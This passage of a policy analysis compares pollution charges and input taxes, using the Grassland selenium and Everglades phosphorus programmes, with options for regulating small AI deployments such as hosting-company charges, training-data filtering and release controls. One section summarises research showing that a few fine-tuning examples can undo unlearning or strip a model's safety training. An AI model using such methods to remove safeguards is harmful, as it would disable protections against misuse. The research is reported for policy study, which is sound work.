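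As stricter rules for the wetland approached, seven irrigation and drainage districts asked to send their water around it, through a canal called the San Luis Drain. The canal belongs to the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which set conditions. EPA's *Water Quality Trading Case Study* describes them:

- The districts together had to stay below monthly and annual caps on selenium, which tightened over time.
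- If they exceeded a cap, they owed a fee that depended on the percentage of the excess.
- If they exceeded the annual cap by more than 20%, all seven would lose the use of the drain.

The districts began using the drain in autumn 1996. Austin, who led the design of the districts' internal rules under an EPA grant, describes the program in *Designing a Nonpoint Source Selenium Load Trading Program* (2001).

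The fees made little economic sense. In the 1999 water year (October 1998 to September 1999), the annual cap was 6,327 pounds. Any excess up to 5% cost the group $63,000, and any excess from 5% to 10% cost $92,000. Going over by 7 pounds therefore cost about $9,000 a pound, while going over by almost 20% cost $119 a pound. Austin argues that the price per pound should stay flat or rise, because each extra pound probably does more harm than the last.

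Even the largest annual fee, at 119 dollars for each of 1,265 pounds, would have come to only about 150,000 dollars, or 1.55 dollars an acre. Austin cites an environmentalist and a regulator who had both advised on the rules and thought the fees worked mainly through the threat of bad publicity, but considered losing the drain a real risk.

The first two years went badly. The group exceeded its caps in six months of the 1997 water year and paid 60,500 dollars. The next year, El Niño brought the heaviest rain in fifty years of records, and the group exceeded its annual cap by 37%, well past the point at which it was supposed to lose the drain. A committee of government agencies decided that the rain qualified for the agreement's exception for events that nobody could foresee or control, so the group kept the drain and paid only 3,400 dollars. This was fair to the farmers, who had irrigated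 very little that winter, but it did not test whether the group would lose the drain if no exception applied.

### How the seven districts divided the bill

The Bureau charged the group as a whole, so the districts had to decide who would pay. In the first year they shared the fees regardless of how much each had discharged. In March 1998 they divided the cap among themselves, based on each district's past selenium load, its total acreage and its acreage with underground drains. Any district that exceeded its share would pay part of the group's fee, in proportion to its excess.

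This rule could leave districts with little reason to clean up. Suppose district A is 100 pounds over its share for the year and district B is 100 pounds under. The group meets its cap and owes no fee, so A pays nothing for its excess and B gets nothing for offsetting it.

The districts fixed this by adding rebates for those that stayed under their share. In the 1999 water year the annual rebate was about 120 dollars a pound, so B would have received 12,000 dollars at A's expense. EPA dates the rebates to 2000, but Austin describes them as part of a rule the districts adopted in January 1999. The districts also agreed to pay for the effects of extraordinary storms from a common fund, because rain affected some districts more than others and nobody could measure the difference.

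District A could also buy B's unused allowance. The districts made 39 such trades, in nine agreements, and most took an hour or less to negotiate. However, the trades totaled only $14,320 and moved 128 pounds of annual allowance, or about 2% of the 1999 cap. The managers used the rebates as a guide to prices, but found it hard to agree because they didn't know how much selenium each of their measures removed. Trading stopped after 2000, when the group no longer exceeded its cap.

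### Why did the selenium fall?

The selenium load fell every year from 1995 to 2001, except in the wet year of 1998, and by 2021 it was 99% lower than in 1995. But EPA cautions that nobody knows how much of the early fall was due to the programme and how much to farmers saving water because of drought. Austin suspects the drought of the early 1990s was the biggest cause. The districts also charged heavy water users higher prices, ran workshops and used $7.7 million in low-interest loans to improve irrigation.

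Weather is a less likely explanation for the later part of the decline, because the load in 1999 was 49% lower than in 1996, a year with similar rainfall and a similar supply of irrigation water. We can't tell from this comparison whether the cause was the fees, the threat of losing the drain or the cheap loans.

The 99% figure also includes selenium that the farms now send somewhere else. Since the end of 2020, the drainage from the irrigation season has gone to a 6,000-acre area where it waters salt-tolerant crops. The Bureau of Reclamation's *2025 Management Agency Agreement Annual Report* (2025) shows how much difference this makes:

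| Pounds of selenium a year | Before the 1996 water year | 2025 water year | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the river system | 8,806 | 25 | 99.7% |
| Leaving the farms | 8,806 | 551 | 94% |

The farms' own reduction is impressive even without the reuse area. But salt is building up in some of the reuse area's fields, where farmers have had to replace alfalfa with a hardier, less profitable grass. A charge on river pollution does not discourage that kind of damage.

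Direct regulation also played a part. State discharge orders have covered the project since 1998, according to the California Water Boards' *Grassland Bypass Project* page. The December 2019 order limits the concentration of selenium in the water, and EPA says the fees are no longer needed. But the limit has not fully solved the problem, since the California page also lists a March 2024 report on excess selenium in Mud Slough, the stream the drain empties into.

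### Phosphorus from the Everglades farms

Florida's programme covers a much larger area, several hundred thousand acres of farmland south of Lake Okeechobee. The land is mostly planted with sugarcane and drains towards the Everglades, where phosphorus from the farms helps cattails crowd out the native sawgrass. State law requires the farm basin as a whole to release 25% less phosphorus than it would have under the practices of 1979 to 1988, adjusted for rainfall.

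The Everglades Forever Act of 1994 also taxed the farmland, partly to pay for treatment marshes. The tax started at $24.89 an acre and rose in steps to $35. Farmers received credits if the basin cut its phosphorus by more than 25%, but the credits could not bring the tax below $24.89. So at most $10.11 an acre depended on the basin's total phosphorus, and the rest was an ordinary land tax.

Farms must also meet practice standards (water officials call these best management practices), which govern how they work rather than how much they pollute. To qualify for a permit, each farm must earn enough points by choosing measures from a list, such as testing the soil before applying fertiliser or holding water back after rain. Farms also sample the water they pump out. The South Florida Water Management District doesn't judge individual farms by these samples as long as the basin meets its target.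 If the basin fails, the district can use the samples to demand more from the farms that release the most pollution.

The basin met its requirement in every year of the programme's first quarter-century, according to the district's annual reports, and the average cut was more than half. But the results varied widely, and even after adjusting for rainfall, the district reported a cut of 79% for 2015 and 27% for 2016. One more bad month in 2016 might have pushed the cut below the required 25%, regardless of what the farmers did.

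The tax credits probably explain little of this success. Since 2014 the tax has been $25 an acre, which leaves almost nothing to gain from beating the target, yet the basin has beaten it by a wide margin in most years. The required practices and the prospect of closer inspection seem more important.

### What the two programmes had in common

We can't tell from two successes which conditions a charge on total pollution needs, especially since both places had several advantages at once. But those advantages help explain why the programmes were workable, and most rivers do not have all of them.

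The polluters in both programmes were already known. The Grassland group had seven members, and every Everglades farm within the programme needs a permit. A regulator with such a list can bill everyone on it, so no polluter can avoid the charge by staying anonymous.

Officials could also measure the water where it left each area. In the Everglades, it left through a limited number of canals and pumping stations. The Grassland farms drained through a single canal, which was so much like a factory pipe that fishermen's groups argued in court that it needed a point-source permit. Some selenium still came in from outside through creeks and underground flows, and the districts never found a way to measure all of it.

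The Grassland farmers already had districts that could act for them. The districts had worked with them on irrigation and drainage for many years, and the district managers met at least once a month. Communication, for which students in a laboratory give up 200 points, therefore took little extra effort. In Florida, a few large sugar companies and a growers' cooperative handle much of the crop, so coordination was probably easier than the number of farms suggests.

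Polluters also had something valuable to lose. The Grassland farmers could lose use of the drain, which mattered far more to them than a fee of $1.55 an acre. The Everglades farms need a permit to discharge their water, and without drainage they could not grow much sugarcane. A charge alone might have needed to be much higher to have the same effect, and would have been harder to get through a legislature.

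Finally, both programmes could measure pollution at points within their basins, so neither was a pure ambient charge. Everglades farms sample the water at their own pumps. The Grassland districts monitored 62 sumps, the pits from which pumps lift drainage water into the canal. The Bureau needed only the total to set the group's fee, but the districts used the sump readings to divide the fee among themselves, so they could deal with free-riding by metering.

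The original difficulty remained only within each district, where several farmers might share a sump and nobody could tell how much selenium each had added. The districts relied on water prices, workshops and loans to address it, rather than a charge on the sump's total.

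## Could small AI deployers be charged for a shared level of harm?

The seven Grassland districts could share a bill because they knew one another and all depended on the same drain. People who run AI models on their own machines have neither advantage, and there are far more of them, so charging them for their combined harm would almost certainly fail. A smaller group, such as the companies that rent out servers, might respond better to a shared charge.

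### A bill for 175,108 hosts

Suppose a regulator could measure the combined harm from the 175,108 exposed hosts that SentinelLABS found, and that one year's harm came to $1 million above the target. Segerson's linear charge makes every member of the group pay for the whole excess, so the regulator would bill each host $1 million, or about $175 billion in total.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Hosts are not operators, and the scan may have counted some machines more than once. But even with 12,000 hosts, roughly the number of real machines on a typical day, the bills would total $12 billion.

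In theory, nobody would receive such a bill, because everyone would take enough care to meet the target. But a small error in measuring harm would be ruinous. If total harm were $100 million, a 1% error could add $1 million to every bill.

Bills this large don't create the right incentive. Someone with $20,000 in savings is bankrupt once the total excess reaches $20,000, or about 11 cents of excess harm per host. Beyond that point, preventing another $100 of harm saves that person nothing.

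Dividing the charge equally among the hosts makes it affordable, at about $5.71 each. But a host that prevents $100 of harm then lowers its own bill by less than a tenth of a cent.

Cooperation could make up for some of the lost incentive. In the first experiment by Sarr and colleagues, groups of eight students who couldn't talk released 110 units of pollution on average. Purely selfish students would have released 152, and the ideal was 64. Free chats lowered the average to 85. People evidently pollute less than self-interest alone would lead them to, but these students still faced an eighth of the full incentive and could see their group's total after every round.

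### What the regulator would be missing

A scan lists the addresses of exposed machines without identifying their owners. Owners can also get off the list by undoing the setting that exposed their machine. A charge on exposed hosts would therefore mainly encourage owners to hide their machines from scans. That would help security, but a scammer who never exposed a machine would pay nothing.

The hosts are in 130 countries, and no authority can tax them all. If the United States charged only the owners of American hosts, they would also pay for harm done by hosts in Beijing, unless someone could separate that harm from harm done by American hosts.

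The charge would be easiest to collect from customers of the big cloud companies, which have about a third of the hosts. These companies already bill their customers and can cut off those who don't pay. SentinelLABS points out that such controls often don't exist for home networks and small rented servers.

Operators would also have to believe that their conduct affects the total. Someone who uses a model to sort letters adds nothing to the harm, so extra care would not lower their bill. They could avoid the bill only by giving up the model or hiding their use of it.

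Most operators are probably in this position. The scan's researchers could read the standing instructions of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. If the same share applied to all hosts, about 13,000 would be potentially harmful and 162,000 would not. Harmless-looking instructions don't prove that a host is harmless, but "could enable" is a much lower bar than causing harm.

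### Is it fair to charge people who did no harm?

The best argument for charging innocent people is that they may be able to stop the guilty. *Collective sanctions widely realized* quotes the law professor Daryl Levinson making this case. On this view, group members who share none of the guilt still pay because they are well placed to identify, monitor and control wrongdoers, and the threat of paying gives them a reason to do so.

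George Fletcher, another law professor quoted there, replies that a duty to help the authorities doesn't justify every way of enforcing it. He was discussing threats of mass destruction against tribes, and such threats are far worse than a tax bill. His objection still applies to a bill that would bankrupt a blameless person, but only weakly to a bill for $5.71.

Charging AI hosts for a shared level of harm would also have practical drawbacks, including people giving up useful private models to avoid the charge. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), a law review article on collective punishment, argues that the few earlier studies of collective liability praise its benefits and mostly ignore its drawbacks.

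Levinson's argument fits the Grassland districts, whose managers met every month and could inspect the sumps, but not strangers on 4,032 networks who can't see the output of one another's models. Charging these strangers would have the drawbacks of collective punishment without the monitoring that is supposed to justify it.

A regulator could exempt anyone who takes a recognised precaution, as Palm-Forster and colleagues did in their experiment with farm subsidies. They chose a visible conservation technology because officials can check it cheaply, for example by remote sensing. Officials could not use remote sensing to check the settings on an AI deployer's laptop.

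### Who could form a smaller group?

Levinson's argument does suggest whom to charge instead: a few organisations that can influence what many deployers do.

| Possible group | What its members could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the main model families | Add safeguards, or stop publishing weights | They can't recall old copies |
| Model hubs, such as Hugging Face | Remove models or warn users | They can't see what people do with a download |
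| Large redistributors | Stop converting models without safeguards | Other accounts can take over the work |
| Hosting companies | Warn customers or cut them off | They don't control machines in homes |

The developers are the smallest group, since three model families dominate the exposed hosts. But much of this year's harm may come from older models, and a charge would mostly affect what the developers publish next. Since they give the weights away, a charge might lead them to stop publishing even when the benefits to the public outweigh the harm.

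Hubs and redistributors also have more influence over future downloads than over models already in use, but hosting companies have a continuing relationship with each customer and can act on a problem immediately. Hosting companies are the most promising group for a shared charge, although the charge would miss the many hosts on home connections.

### A charge that polluters can avoid

A regulator might not have to impose the charge. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) analyses a scheme in which polluters first get a chance to meet a target voluntarily. If they meet it, the regulator repeats the offer the next year. If they don't, the regulator studies the farms and imposes a permanent tax on total pollution above a cut-off. When the threat of the tax works, the regulator never has to pay for the study or collect the tax.

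The cut-off determines whether the threat is strong enough. In the earlier example of ten polluters, the target is 60 units, the tax is 4 dollars per unit, and each polluter must spend 8 dollars a year on its share of the clean-up. If the cut-off is also 60, a polluter can skip the clean-up in the first year and save 8 dollars. Once the tax takes effect, everyone cleans up, pollution falls to 60 and nobody owes anything, so the polluter keeps the 8 dollars it saved.

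If the cut-off is 58 instead, each polluter will owe 8 dollars every year even after pollution has fallen to 60. At an interest rate of 5%, those future payments are worth 160 dollars today, so saving 8 dollars now is a bad bargain. In general, cleaning up voluntarily is worthwhile for a polluter if the others do their part and:

cut-off ≤ target − (interest rate × yearly clean-up cost) / tax rate

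In the example, the right-hand side is 60 − (0.05 × 8) / 4, or 59.9 units. If polluters' costs differ, the cut-off has to be low enough for the polluter with the highest cost.

However, the scheme has the same weakness as the fixed penalty. If polluters expect one another to do nothing, each will do nothing and wait for the tax.

Polluters can also free-ride. With a cut-off of 58, a polluter would cut up to about 5.5 units to avoid the tax, though its efficient share is 4. A neighbour could then cut only 2.5, and the group would still meet the target, but at a higher total cost. Segerson and Wu proved that when farms differ, no cut-off can both make the cheapest clean-up an equilibrium and rule out free-riding.

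Both problems disappear if the tax also applies to the year in which the group missed the target and its cut-off equals the target. Polluters then have the same incentives as if the tax had been in force from the start. In the example, each polluter would cut 4 units even if it expected the others to do nothing.

These results assume that polluters believe the regulator will carry out the threat, and that the threat continues after a good year. Each polluter must also be able to afford its clean-up, though not necessarily the full tax. The regulator could threaten to cut subsidies instead of imposing a tax.

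### How well did the threat work in the laboratory?

Suter, Vossler and colleagues tested the scheme on groups of six students in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (2006). Without any policy, each group released about 120 units of pollution, and the target was 72. A group that missed the target faced three rounds of tax before getting another chance. In one version, the more a group missed the target by, the further the tax cut-off fell below the target, so doing nothing was no longer an equilibrium.

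| Cut-off | Could students talk? | Rounds in which groups met the target voluntarily, out of 18 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | No | 1.5 | 80% |
| 50 | No | 5.75 | 75% |
| Depends on the size of the miss | No | 3.5 | 82% |
| 50 | Yes | 17 | 98% |

Each row shows the average for four groups. These averages slightly exaggerate the failures, because a group that kept missing the target spent most of its time under the tax and had only five voluntary rounds. Still, eight of the twelve groups that couldn't talk never met the target voluntarily.

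In the first round under the threat, about 80% of the students who couldn't talk cut at least their share. If each student independently has an 80% chance of doing so, all members of a group of six will do so only 26% of the time, and all members of a group of 20 about 1% of the time. Members who cut more than their share can make up for others, so a larger group wouldn't always fail, but it would need much more coordination.

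Talking almost completely solved this problem. The only miss by a group that could talk happened because a student typed the wrong number, and the student apologised at the next chat. The whole group still paid the tax for three rounds.

Even when group members did not talk to each other, threatening the tax was about as efficient overall as imposing it (82%), because the tax took effect whenever a group failed. This backup is missing for AI hosts, since a tax on them would be hard to collect.

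Suter and colleagues doubted that a retroactive tax would be practical. It would make the voluntary scheme less attractive politically, and it would be difficult to collect if many firms had come and gone in the meantime. AI hosts often come and go, and more than a third of those in the scan appeared only once. Hosting companies are much easier to find a year later than the AI hosts themselves.

### How Dutch hosting companies responded to a threat

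The Netherlands has tried something similar with companies whose servers held child sexual abuse images. In 2018 the industry agreed to remove such images within 24 hours of a notice. In 2020 the justice minister wrote to 17 companies whose servers were found to hold them and gave the companies until September to act. The minister was also preparing a law to fine companies that were too slow (Government of the Netherlands, *ICT companies should do more to remove child sexual abuse*, 2020). The bill allowed fines of up to 4% of turnover (Government of the Netherlands, *Obligation for ICT firms to remove child pornography from servers*, 2021).

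The hotline could trace each image to a company, so this was not an ambient charge. But it is evidence of how hosting companies behave when someone measures their performance and threatens a penalty.

Some of them responded strongly. NForce, a medium-sized company, had received over 90% of the reports in 2020 and 2021, but Lone, Gañán and van Eeten (2022) found in *CSAM Hosting Monitor* that its count fell to zero in January 2022. They think the improvements at the targeted companies probably wouldn't have happened without the public-private initiative. In *Tackling CSAM hosting in the Netherlands*, the Dutch hotline told INHOPE that the companies the minister had named became quicker to respond.

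NForce's count fell because the company had asked the customers whose websites held the images to leave. These customers were legitimate businesses whose users had uploaded the images. They moved to hosts outside the Netherlands, where Lone and colleagues warn they may be harder to reach. Another company, which had only recently drawn attention, left 94% of reported images online for at least 48 hours. Across all companies, the share of images removed within a day rose only from 84% to 87%.

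The country as a whole still has a serious problem. Later research attributed more than 60% of Western Europe's abuse material to Dutch servers, according to Terre des Hommes' *New report states the Netherlands hosts most of Europe’s Child Sexual Abuse*. Childlight (2025) cautions that better detection can make one country look worse than another.

### A design for hosting companies

A scheme for AI might cover the ten hosting companies with the most exposed model servers in one country. The numbers here are invented:

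- Measured quantity: an independent scanner counts servers on the ten companies' networks that still let strangers use a model without a password a week after the company received a warning. It reports the average for each quarter.
- Target: the ten companies together have no more than 2,000 such servers, down from 4,000.
- Trigger: the group misses the target for two quarters in a row, so that one typing error or bad scan isn't enough.
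- Consequence: every company pays 50 dollars for each server above the target, for both of those quarters and any later ones.

If the count were 2,400, each company would owe 20,000 dollars for the quarter, a nuisance for a hosting company but not a disaster. The 50 dollars should equal the harm one such server does in a quarter, but nobody has estimated that harm.

The scanner can identify which company each server belongs to, so the regulator could charge each company for its own servers. A shared target is useful because customers can move between companies. Under separate charges, a company could avoid paying by sending careless customers to a competitor. Under a shared target, it would gain nothing by doing this if the competitor were also in the group, so it would do better to help those customers set passwords. The companies could also warn one another about bad customers, if competition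 law allowed it.

Companies could still game the scheme, most easily by blocking the scanner's addresses, which would remove a server from the count while leaving it open to everyone else. This is a realistic worry, since the Dutch government accused one company, IP Volume, of using technical obstacles to avoid dealing with notices. The scanner would need to use addresses the companies didn't recognise.

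A hosting company could also remove servers from its own count by listing customers as the party responsible for abuse in internet address records. The Dutch monitor used those records to decide whom to count. The AI scheme would have to count everything on a company's network, regardless of who was listed as responsible. Even then, companies could push customers abroad, as NForce did, or ban small AI projects, which would shift the burden back to harmless deployers.

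An outsider with a grudge could also push the whole group over the target by renting a few hundred cheap servers and leaving them open. Researchers' decoys could have the same effect by accident.

The most serious weakness is that open servers are only a proxy for harm. If thousands of owners set passwords, the group could meet its target while a scammer whose server was never open to strangers continued as before. Charging for actual scams would avoid this problem, but only if someone could trace the scams to the companies' networks. A regulator who could trace them to individual servers would have little need for a shared charge.

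## Would controlling the inputs work better?

A charge on total harm requires a list of people to bill, and nobody has such a list for small AI deployments. A fertiliser tax doesn't need one, because the government can collect it from a few manufacturers and importers, and farmers then pay it as part of the price. Taxes and limits on farm inputs have reduced pollution in several countries, though often by less than governments hoped. With AI, the most important input is a file that people can copy almost for free and use forever, so controls on it can do a lot before the developer publishes it but very little afterwards.

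### Taxing an input by the harm it does

Griffin and Bromley set out a theory of input controls in 1982. A regulator who can't measure each farm's runoff may still be able to estimate it from observable choices, such as how much fertiliser the farm buys and what it grows, and tax those instead.

The right tax on each input is the expected damage from one more unit of it:

tax per unit of input = expected extra runoff per extra unit × damage per unit of runoff

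If another kilogram of fertiliser adds 0.4 kilograms of nitrogen to the river on average, and each kilogram of nitrogen there does 10 dollars of damage, the tax should be 4 dollars per kilogram of fertiliser. Some inputs reduce runoff, such as nitrogen inhibitors, which keep nitrogen in the soil for longer. For these, the same calculation gives a negative tax, or subsidy.

Farmers would find this tax more predictable than an ambient charge because they know the price before they buy. The USDA Economic Research Service adds that each farmer needs information only about their own farm.

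In *The Relative Efficiency of Agricultural Source Water Pollution Control Policies*, Shortle and Dunn (1986) compared incentives and mandatory standards, each applied either to farming practices or to a farm's estimated runoff. They concluded that well-designed incentives for farming practices should generally do best. Farmers know more than the regulator about what a change would cost them, and an incentive lets them act on that knowledge.

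The "well-designed" condition is hard to meet. To clean up at the lowest cost, the regulator has to tax or subsidise every input that affects runoff, at a separate rate for each farm. It may also have to pay farmers to change technology, since a fertiliser tax won't necessarily lead them to buy different machinery. This would be expensive to run, so real input taxes tend to cover a few products at one national rate.

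### Why a single rate misses its target

Suppose two farms each use 100 kilograms of fertiliser, and 40% of it reaches the river from the sandy farm but only 10% from the clay farm. If each kilogram that reaches the river does 10 dollars of damage, the right tax per kilogram of fertiliser is 4 dollars on the sandy farm and 1 dollar on the clay farm. Each farm uses 10 kilograms less for every dollar of tax. The first kilogram a farm gives up costs it almost nothing and the last costs it as much as the tax, so the average cost per kilogram given up is half the tax.

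| Tax per kilogram | Sandy farm uses | Clay farm uses | Damage | Cost to farms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 kg | 100 kg | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| $2.50 for both | 75 kg | 75 kg | $375 | $62.50 | $437.50 |
| $4 and $1 | 60 kg | 90 kg | $330 | $85 | $415 |

Each tax reduces total fertiliser use by 50 kilograms. But the best single rate cuts use too little on the sandy farm and too much on the clay farm. It saves society $62.50 out of a possible $85, or 74%.

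A single rate does much worse if a few users cause most of the harm. When all users respond equally to the price, as they do here, the share of the possible saving that the best single rate achieves is:

(average harm per unit)² / average of (harm per unit)²

Suppose 99 out of 100 AI users do no harm, and the other does $100 of harm per unit of some input. The average harm is $1 per unit and the average of the squared harms is 100, so charging everyone the same rate achieves 1% of the possible saving. Harmless users also make 99% of the cuts in input use, and they give up something useful with each one.

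Taxing one input can also lead people to substitute another harmful one. The USDA economists give the example of a herbicide tax, which may lead farmers to control weeds by ploughing, and this washes more soil into the river. Braden and Segerson's AERE paper analyses a farm with two polluting inputs when the regulator can observe and tax only one. The farmer still uses too much of the other input, and may use even more of it to replace the taxed one. Braden and Segerson showed that adding an input tax to an imperfect liability rule can therefore leave society worse off than the liability rule alone.

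### What fertiliser taxes and quotas achieved

Sweden taxed nitrogen fertiliser until 2010, at about 0.18 euros per kilogram of nitrogen. Andersen and Bonnis (2021), in *Climate mitigation co-benefits from sustainable nutrient management in agriculture*, cite an estimate by Sweden's National Institute of Economic Research that the tax reduced nitrogen use by about 6%, or 10,000 tonnes a year. The reduction cost only about 0.09 euros per kilogram, half the tax.

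The Swedish institute also estimated a long-run price elasticity of −0.4, meaning that a 10% higher price reduces use by about 4%. If use kept falling in that proportion, halving fertiliser use through price alone would require the price to more than double. If instead each further 10% rise cut the remaining use by 4%, the price would have to reach more than five times its original level.

Results elsewhere are harder to interpret. Rougoor, Van Zeijts and colleagues (2001) studied levies in Austria, Finland and Sweden that ranged from 10% to 72% of the fertiliser price, and found elasticities between −0.1 and −0.5. Austrian use fell by 15%, even though manufacturers didn't pass the levy on to farmers at first. Price can't explain all of that fall, and growing environmental awareness may have contributed. Finnish use fell by 11%, but Andersen and Bonnis caution that the evidence doesn't show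 that the tax caused the whole reduction.

*Efficacité et limites d'une taxe sur les engrais azotés* compared sixteen European countries and found no structural effect of nitrogen taxes. This suggests that taxes at these rates don't transform farming, though an effect as small as Sweden's could still exist, since it would be hard to detect among countries with different crops, soils and farm policies.

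The tax rates were also low compared with the damage. Andersen and Bonnis cite European estimates that each kilogram of surplus nitrogen that leaches into water does 3 euros of damage on average, with a range from 0.30 to 10 euros. Even if only a fifth of fertiliser nitrogen leached, a tax matching the average damage would be about 0.60 euros per kilogram, more than three times the Swedish rate.

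Andersen and Bonnis would prefer to tax each farm's nitrogen surplus, at 1 to 2 euros per kilogram. The surplus is roughly the nitrogen a farm buys in fertiliser and feed minus the nitrogen it sells in crops, so a farmer whose crops absorb the fertiliser would pay little. A similar tax on AI would require records of how much of a model's output was useful, and nobody keeps such records for models run on private laptops.

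Denmark relied on nitrogen quotas. Each farm owes a penalty of 1.34 euros for every kilogram it uses above its quota, or double that for large excesses. According to IGES, Danish use of commercial nitrogen fertiliser fell from 394,000 tonnes in 1990 to 203,900 in 2011. Kronvang (2017) reports that nitrate leaching from farmland fell from 311,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year in 1985 to 162,000 in 2003. This roughly met the national target of halving it, but ten years late.

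The quotas don't account for all of the fall in leaching, which DLG's *N fertiliser application* attributes above all to strict rules on liquid manure, together with intensive advice to farmers. Monitoring also found that 15% of farmland exceeded its quota by at least 10 kilograms per hectare.

Denmark could run this system because its farmers submit their data electronically every year, officials can check any farm, and there are only about 9,500 full-time farms by DLG's count. The country is now moving closer to the separate rates that economists recommend. AFP's *Denmark targets farm nitrogen emissions to boost water quality* (2025) reports that from 2027 each farmer's quota will depend on how much nitrogen emissions need to fall in the local catchment.

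### A pesticide tax that improved

Denmark's pesticide tax shows why it matters what exactly a government taxes. From 1996 the tax was a percentage of the price. Newer pesticides were often less hazardous but more expensive, so farmers paid more tax on them than on older, more dangerous pesticides.

The government had hoped to halve pesticide use by 1997. It met that goal in kilograms of active ingredient, but the number of standard doses fell by only 8%, presumably because farmers had switched to products that need fewer kilograms per dose. The government raised the tax from 37% to 54% in 1998, but retailers offset part of it by cutting their insecticide prices by 6%.

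In 2013 Denmark began to tax pesticides according to their toxicity. The Nordic Council of Ministers reports that the toxic load, calculated from sales, fell by 46% between 2011 and 2021. Other farm policies probably contributed, and sales of some harmful products didn't change. Still, the result was much better than under the old tax. After reviewing charges in four countries, the Council concluded that the precision of a charge often matters more than its level.

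The first results overstated the tax's effect. An early review put the pesticide load about 57% below its 2011 level, but farmers had stocked up before the new tax began and were still spraying what they had bought. They stocked up again in 2022, before another tax change. Pesticide stocks eventually run out, so stockpiling only delays the effect of a tax, but someone who downloads an AI model before a restriction begins can keep using it indefinitely.

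### Which inputs does a small deployment need?

A small deployment needs a computer and a copy of a model trained on a large amount of data. Anyone who rents a server or sells the model's output also needs a way to make or receive payments.

| Input | Who could control it | Cost to lawful users | Easy way around the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and rented computing | Chip makers, shops, cloud companies | Higher prices, less privacy | Use a computer one already owns |
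| Training data | The developer, before training | Less help with related lawful work | Choose another developer's model |
| Released weights | The developer, at release | No private or customised use of the model | Keep an older model or find a foreign one |
| Repackaged copies | Hubs, registries, redistributors | Some harmless models disappear | Download elsewhere or convert the model oneself |
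| Payments | Banks, card networks, payment companies | Some lawful businesses lose their accounts | Use free software or cryptocurrency |

### Chips and rented computing

Governments that regulate AI computing have mostly regulated training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. SentinelLABS found models of this size most often on exposed machines.

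Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that these thresholds don't apply to the computing used to run models, and that compression can move a capable model from a data centre to a home computer. Ansari rated twenty ways to govern models in use and found that the basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial operation. But the ratings are for large commercial providers and don't cover models on private hardware.

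A tax on home hardware would burden the wrong people. Suppose a graphics card costs 2,500 dollars, lasts three years and writes one scam email every ten seconds, or about 9.5 million emails in total. A 20% tax would add 500 dollars to the price of the card, which is about a two-hundredth of a cent per email. That is too little for a scammer to notice, but a student who wants the card for video games or homework would notice the higher price.

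Cloud companies could do more, since they already know who pays them. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for these companies to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks verify their customers. This suits training, where a few customers rent thousands of chips for months. Checking everyone who rents one chip for an afternoon would cost more and reduce the privacy of many harmless people. A scammer using a gaming computer at home would avoid the check.

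Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests building controls into chips so that they could prove what they were running or limit unapproved work. Such controls might eventually reach home computers, but Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties concerns are serious obstacles. Keeping uncontrolled chips off the market would also be hard. In 2025, American prosecutors broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

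### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Developers can leave dangerous text out of the data before training a model, and every later copy of the model inherits the effect. This is like limiting the amount of cadmium allowed in fertiliser.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text (roughly two thousand books). The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models with protections added after training. Filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the question, for instance from a web search.

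Protections that developers add after training are much easier to undo. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues that weakened a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The weakness isn't limited to open models, because that model was a closed one that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service. OpenAI could close that service, but no developer can stop someone from fine-tuning a model stored on their own computer.

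Filtering works less well when the dangerous skill is closely related to a useful one. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model failed twice as many tasks as before, but it still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. The filtering probably had a limited effect because breaking into software requires much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. Removing cadmium doesn't reduce a farmer's harvest, because crops don't need it, but removing all knowledge of software flaws would make a model a worse programmer.

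Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction. The evidence suggests that filtering is better at preventing complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Finding every harmful passage in a very large dataset is also difficult. For scams and fake reviews, there is hardly anything to filter, because a model that can write a polite email to a customer can also write one that pretends to come from a bank.

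Even a perfect filter protects only the models whose developers use it. A person who wants hacking help will choose the most capable unfiltered model that runs on their computer.

### Why weights differ from fertiliser

If a fertiliser tax turns out to be too low, the government can raise it, and next season's purchases will fall. Raising a tax on model downloads wouldn't help, because one person could pay it and share the file with everyone else.

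Controls on a model's release also have to work the first time. Before release, a developer can withhold the weights or test them for longer. Afterwards, the developer can offer a better or safer model, but users who are content with the old one can ignore it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages safeguards, documentation and warnings before release, because developers of open models can hardly monitor them afterwards.

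Licences do little to change this. Meta prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes. A licence may influence a company with a legal department and a reputation to protect, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous person who intends to commit fraud.

A single country can delay the spread of a capability only until someone elsewhere publishes an equally good model. If the United States had banned American developers from releasing weights in 2026, users everywhere could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was ahead of every American open model. A ban would achieve more if the countries with the leading developers agreed on it, or if no foreign developer was close behind.

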